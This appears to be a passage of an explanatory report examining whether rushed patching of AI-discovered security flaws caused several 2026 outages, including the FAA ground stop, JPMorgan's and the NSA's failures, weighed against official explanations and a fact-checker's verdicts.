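Everyone involved in the December testimony agreed that messages had flooded the network. They disagreed about who or what was to blame.

In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", which a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made worse. The company said it had taken immediate measures to stop the flood from recurring and had asked the router manufacturer to modify its software as a more permanent fix.

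HPE replied that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that nobody had asked it for a software update. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, had earlier said that the device was a simple bridge between old circuits and new ones, not a router. If HPE is right, L3Harris may have asked Cisco, which made the older routers, for the update. L3Harris would not tell Burke which company it meant, and Cisco did not respond. In a report that ABC News ran as *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), the Associated Press had understood the request to be for the new routers, but L3Harris's statement did not specify which routers.

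Duffy was blunter at the Senate hearing, where he said of L3Harris, "This was our vendor's error." According to *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), he told senators that the equipment was not defective and that the problem was its configuration and its place in the network. He also blamed poor network monitoring and admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor more closely.

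Duffy said L3Harris had still not handed over its logs from the outage. The company disputes this. Shortly after the hearing, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy's memo mentioned possible misrepresentations about pre-deployment testing, along with problems in the installation and the response. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation and would cooperate.

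Most of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Bedford blamed a "bad installation", but he also spoke of a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same time. On that reading, the root cause was a network in which a new device could flood old equipment, and the trigger was the forced installation over a bad line. L3Harris mainly described the root cause, while Duffy mainly said who should have prevented the failure.

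This would also help answer Senator Maria Cantwell's question about why this installation disrupted the whole network when 68 earlier ones had not. If the flood needed an unusual combination of faults, it is not surprising that the earlier installations didn't cause one. However, MPR News reported that another device, which technicians had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also "acted up". That is hard to reconcile with officials' statements that the earlier installations had gone without any problems, and it suggests that the El Dorado incident was not entirely exceptional.

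ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) described Bedford's finding as a preliminary root cause. The inspector general may well change the details, and perhaps the division of blame. A finding that a patching accident was responsible would be much more surprising, because the FAA, its contractor and HPE all traced the ground stop to the same installation of new hardware, though they disagreed about the rest.

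### Did the new device have a security purpose?

Replacing old hardware can be a security measure. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for old models, so replacing the machine may be the only way to remove a flaw. If AI had found a dangerous flaw in the FAA's old Cisco routers and the agency had rushed to replace them, the private account would fit the ground stop, at least loosely.

There is no sign that this happened. Officials said the El Dorado work was part of a routine replacement of copper wire with fibre, and L3Harris explained the switch by saying that copper telephone lines are becoming "increasingly unsupportable". Bedford had called the replacement of some 2,000 old Cisco routers with Juniper ones "ordinary course-of-business stuff".

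Bedford said the FAA had completed 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre and had 1,500 to go. That makes the programme 71% complete, which matches L3Harris's figure of more than 70%. L3Harris said it had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites over the years, so the programme can't have started as a response to whatever AI models found in 2026.

(The first attempt at El Dorado fell on 21 October, the day PHP's maintainers released their emergency patches. It is a tempting coincidence, but a fibre conversion in Arkansas is no way to fix a programming language for websites.)

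The private account is about haste to repair security flaws, and Bedford described nothing of the kind. The only patch involved is the software change that L3Harris has requested, which would be part of the fix. His testimony does include a different kind of haste, since a technician forced through an installation that was visibly going wrong. Many of the general lessons about rushed patching apply to that too, especially the advice to stop and roll back.

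### What this does to a claim about all the outages

According to Slashdot's extract, Jeff Stein's story in The Washington Sun began by attributing "this week's widespread tech outages" to attempts to fix flaws found by AI. That explanation is not true of every outage in the news.

The story can't be defended by reading "this week" strictly, because Stein went on to name the flight halt as one of the failures in question. Stein wrote on a Tuesday, and the ground stop had been on the previous Friday, the day after Microsoft's outage started. A strict reading would exclude both and cover only JPMorgan, United, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. Nobody has disproved the sentence for any of those five.

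How much the mistake should count against the rest of the private account depends on who made it. Bank executives and NSA officials had no first-hand knowledge of the FAA's network, so an error about it is weak evidence that they misunderstood their own. But somebody between the engineers and the newspaper took an explanation that may have been right for one system and applied it to another, and the same thing could have happened with JPMorgan.

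Forlini's article in Fortune made a weaker claim, attributing only "some outages" to patches for AI-found flaws, so one failure with an unrelated cause does not contradict it.

Microsoft's outage is less clear-cut. The faulty change had been running since the summer, so a rush of patches in November did not create the defect. Patching could still have helped trigger the failure if the "planned maintenance" on the gateway that week consisted of installing November's security patches, but the root cause would still be a badly tested change from July. Either way, the outage is evidence against the retellings that added Microsoft to Stein's list, not against his own story.

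### "Routine maintenance" and urgent patching at the NSA

The NSA's trouble "during scheduled routine maintenance" and the PHP patching that Clayton blamed could be the same event. An agency that installs patches during monthly maintenance could fairly call the November session routine, even if one of the patches fixed an alarming flaw.

The NSA also used the word "during," which gives the timing of the trouble but not its cause. Clayton supplied a cause, so he added to the agency's statement without contradicting it.

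The NSA's wording is harder to reconcile with a rush. NSANet failed 27 days after the PHP patches came out. NIST advises installing emergency patches within hours or days, so by that standard the agency was either slow or not treating NSANet as an emergency. It had a decent reason not to, because the PHP flaws were most dangerous on web servers that strangers could reach, and a classified internal network should not have any. CISA's directive does not bind the NSA, but under the directive's four questions, a flaw on such a network would not get the three-day deadline.

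Hurry may still have played a part. The agency may have spent those weeks patching its public-facing systems, then reached NSANet with a backlog of other patches to install at the same time. A session scheduled weeks ahead could then still have involved more changes than staff could test. Nobody has reported this, though, and the simplest reading of the public evidence is that the NSA was doing ordinary maintenance that included a PHP patch, and something did not restart.

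A named official has confirmed one of the three parts of the private account for the NSA, and AI's role in the PHP flaws is publicly documented. The claim that volume or speed overwhelmed the network rests on Stein's unnamed sources and Senator Warner's general remarks.

### A "software bug" and a patch at JPMorgan

Joe Evangelisti explained JPMorgan's outage in a single sentence, which blamed "a software bug" in the bank's own hardware, Bussewitz and Sweet reported.

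If the private account is right about the bank, it had two separate faults. One was a security flaw that an AI model found, which an attacker might have used but was doing no harm on Monday morning. The other was the bug that stopped the machine. Evangelisti mentioned only the bug, and he had no need to mention the security flaw because it did not keep customers out of their accounts.

Outages with different causes can all be accurately described as "a software bug". Suppose a bank installs a manufacturer's security patch on a storage unit on Saturday night, and the unit fails on Monday. The patch may have contained a mistake, which would make the patch the root cause. Or the mistake may have been in the unit for years until the restart after patching exposed it, which would make the old mistake the root cause and the patching the trigger. Or the patch may have been harmless, and Monday's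 heavy traffic would have exposed the old mistake anyway.

The two outages with detailed explanations suggest how much a one-sentence summary can leave out. A spokesman could truthfully have called Microsoft's outage a software bug in some servers, without mentioning a July change, the weaker test machines or the missing capacity, and could have called the FAA's "a configuration issue". Someone with only those summaries couldn't tell that neither failure involved a November security patch. JPMorgan's sentence is no more informative, and it may leave out a patch or nothing important.

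The timing fits a faulty patch reasonably well, because banks like to do maintenance at weekends and a mistake would often come to light on Monday. But Monday is also a busy day, when an old bug would be more likely to appear even without a new patch. The Treasury's warning to bank chiefs in April makes it likely that JPMorgan was installing more security patches than usual in 2026, but that is not evidence about the machine that failed.

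As of early December, neither JPMorgan nor any supplier or regulator appears to have published a root cause. Three facts would settle the matter: the date the bug entered the machine's software, the last change before the failure, and the reason for that change.

### Crosscheck's verdicts

The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined Stein's story the day after it appeared, and divided it into one explicit claim and two implied ones. Crosscheck gave these verdicts:

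- **Misleading:** bank chiefs and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches had overwhelmed systems and caused the outages.
- **Unproven:** the outages came from a new, systemic risk, in which AI speeds up patching and the patches overwhelm legacy systems.
- **Unproven:** officials were more candid about this cause in private than in public.

Its summary gave a reason. The official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA, Crosscheck wrote, "contradict that account".

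Crosscheck was right that the FAA's explanation contradicts the private account, but wrong about JPMorgan's and the NSA's. The FAA contradiction is clearer now than when Crosscheck published, because Bedford and L3Harris did not give their detailed versions until almost two weeks later. JPMorgan's explanation and the private account could both be true, because a patch can contain a bug or expose one. The same applies to the NSA's, because patching is a common form of maintenance. An explanation that leaves out AI-found flaws fails to confirm the account, but that is a much weaker objection than a contradiction.

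The claim that Crosscheck rated "misleading" also contains two questions: whether executives and the NSA told Congress something, and whether what they said was correct. The public explanations, such as the one involving a router in Arkansas, are relevant only to the second. If Crosscheck had separated the two, "unproven" would have been the natural verdict on the first, and the second would have needed a different answer for each organisation.

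In Crosscheck's defence, "misleading" fairly describes the impression a hasty reader would get from the headline, which presents "Bank CEOs" as explaining the outages in general. A true report of what people said can still leave readers with a false belief about what happened, such as that a patch had grounded the nation's aircraft.

The conclusion about systemic risk holds up well. A named official has linked only one of the seven outages to security patching, and one case does not establish a pattern. The conclusion about candour perhaps gave too much weight to the idea that officials had kept the cause to themselves. Clayton's televised explanation of the NSA case is the most specific anyone has given.

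### Why private and public accounts can differ

Some differences between what an organisation tells officials and what it tells customers come from the rules it works under.

Banks have a confidential channel for reporting serious computer incidents to their regulators. In November 2021 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule requiring a bank to notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that such an incident has occurred. The rule covers both accidents and attacks that seriously disrupt a bank's operations or its service to a large share of its customers. One example the regulators gave is a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages. They may have amended the details since 2021.

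The rule does not require banks to notify the public, and the regulators treat the notices as confidential. A bank that determined at 9 a.m. on Monday that it had a serious incident would have until 9 p.m. on Tuesday to tell its regulator, but the rule sets no deadline for telling customers why they could not log in. It also does not require the bank to identify the root cause, because the regulators wanted an early warning.

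A gap between private and public explanations can therefore be ordinary, but that does not confirm Stein's story. Under the rule, information goes to regulators, whereas Stein reported conversations with members of Congress. Nobody has said publicly whether JPMorgan filed a notice or what it contained.

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But the rule covers only unauthorised incidents. A bank that breaks its own machine with a patch has authorised the work, so this rule would not require it to explain the failure publicly.

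What the NSA must tell Congress differs more sharply from what it must tell the public. Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about their activities, while a 1959 law exempts the NSA from disclosing its organisation or activities to the public. It would therefore be normal for officials to give the committees a detailed account of a failure on NSANet and give reporters only a few sentences.

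An organisation that is still installing a patch has good security reasons, as well as legal ones, to say little about which of its systems lack it. This applies less to PHP, whose flaws had been public for weeks when NSANet failed.

Explanations also change as engineers learn more. The FAA is the best example, because so much of its investigation took place in public. On 16 November Duffy said a flood had hit old Cisco machines. *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin had suggested superintelligence as the cause of the outages a day before the FAA switched off its new Juniper routers. On the 17th a source close to the incident told Burke and Narcisi (2026), in *FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers*, that nobody had established that the device had malfunctioned. L3Harris blamed incompatible routers on the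 30th, Bedford added the faulty fibre line the next day, and on 2 December Duffy said the equipment had not been defective. Evangelisti gave his explanation while JPMorgan was still restoring its systems, so an executive who spoke to Congress even a day later could have known more than he did, or could have been passing on a newer guess.
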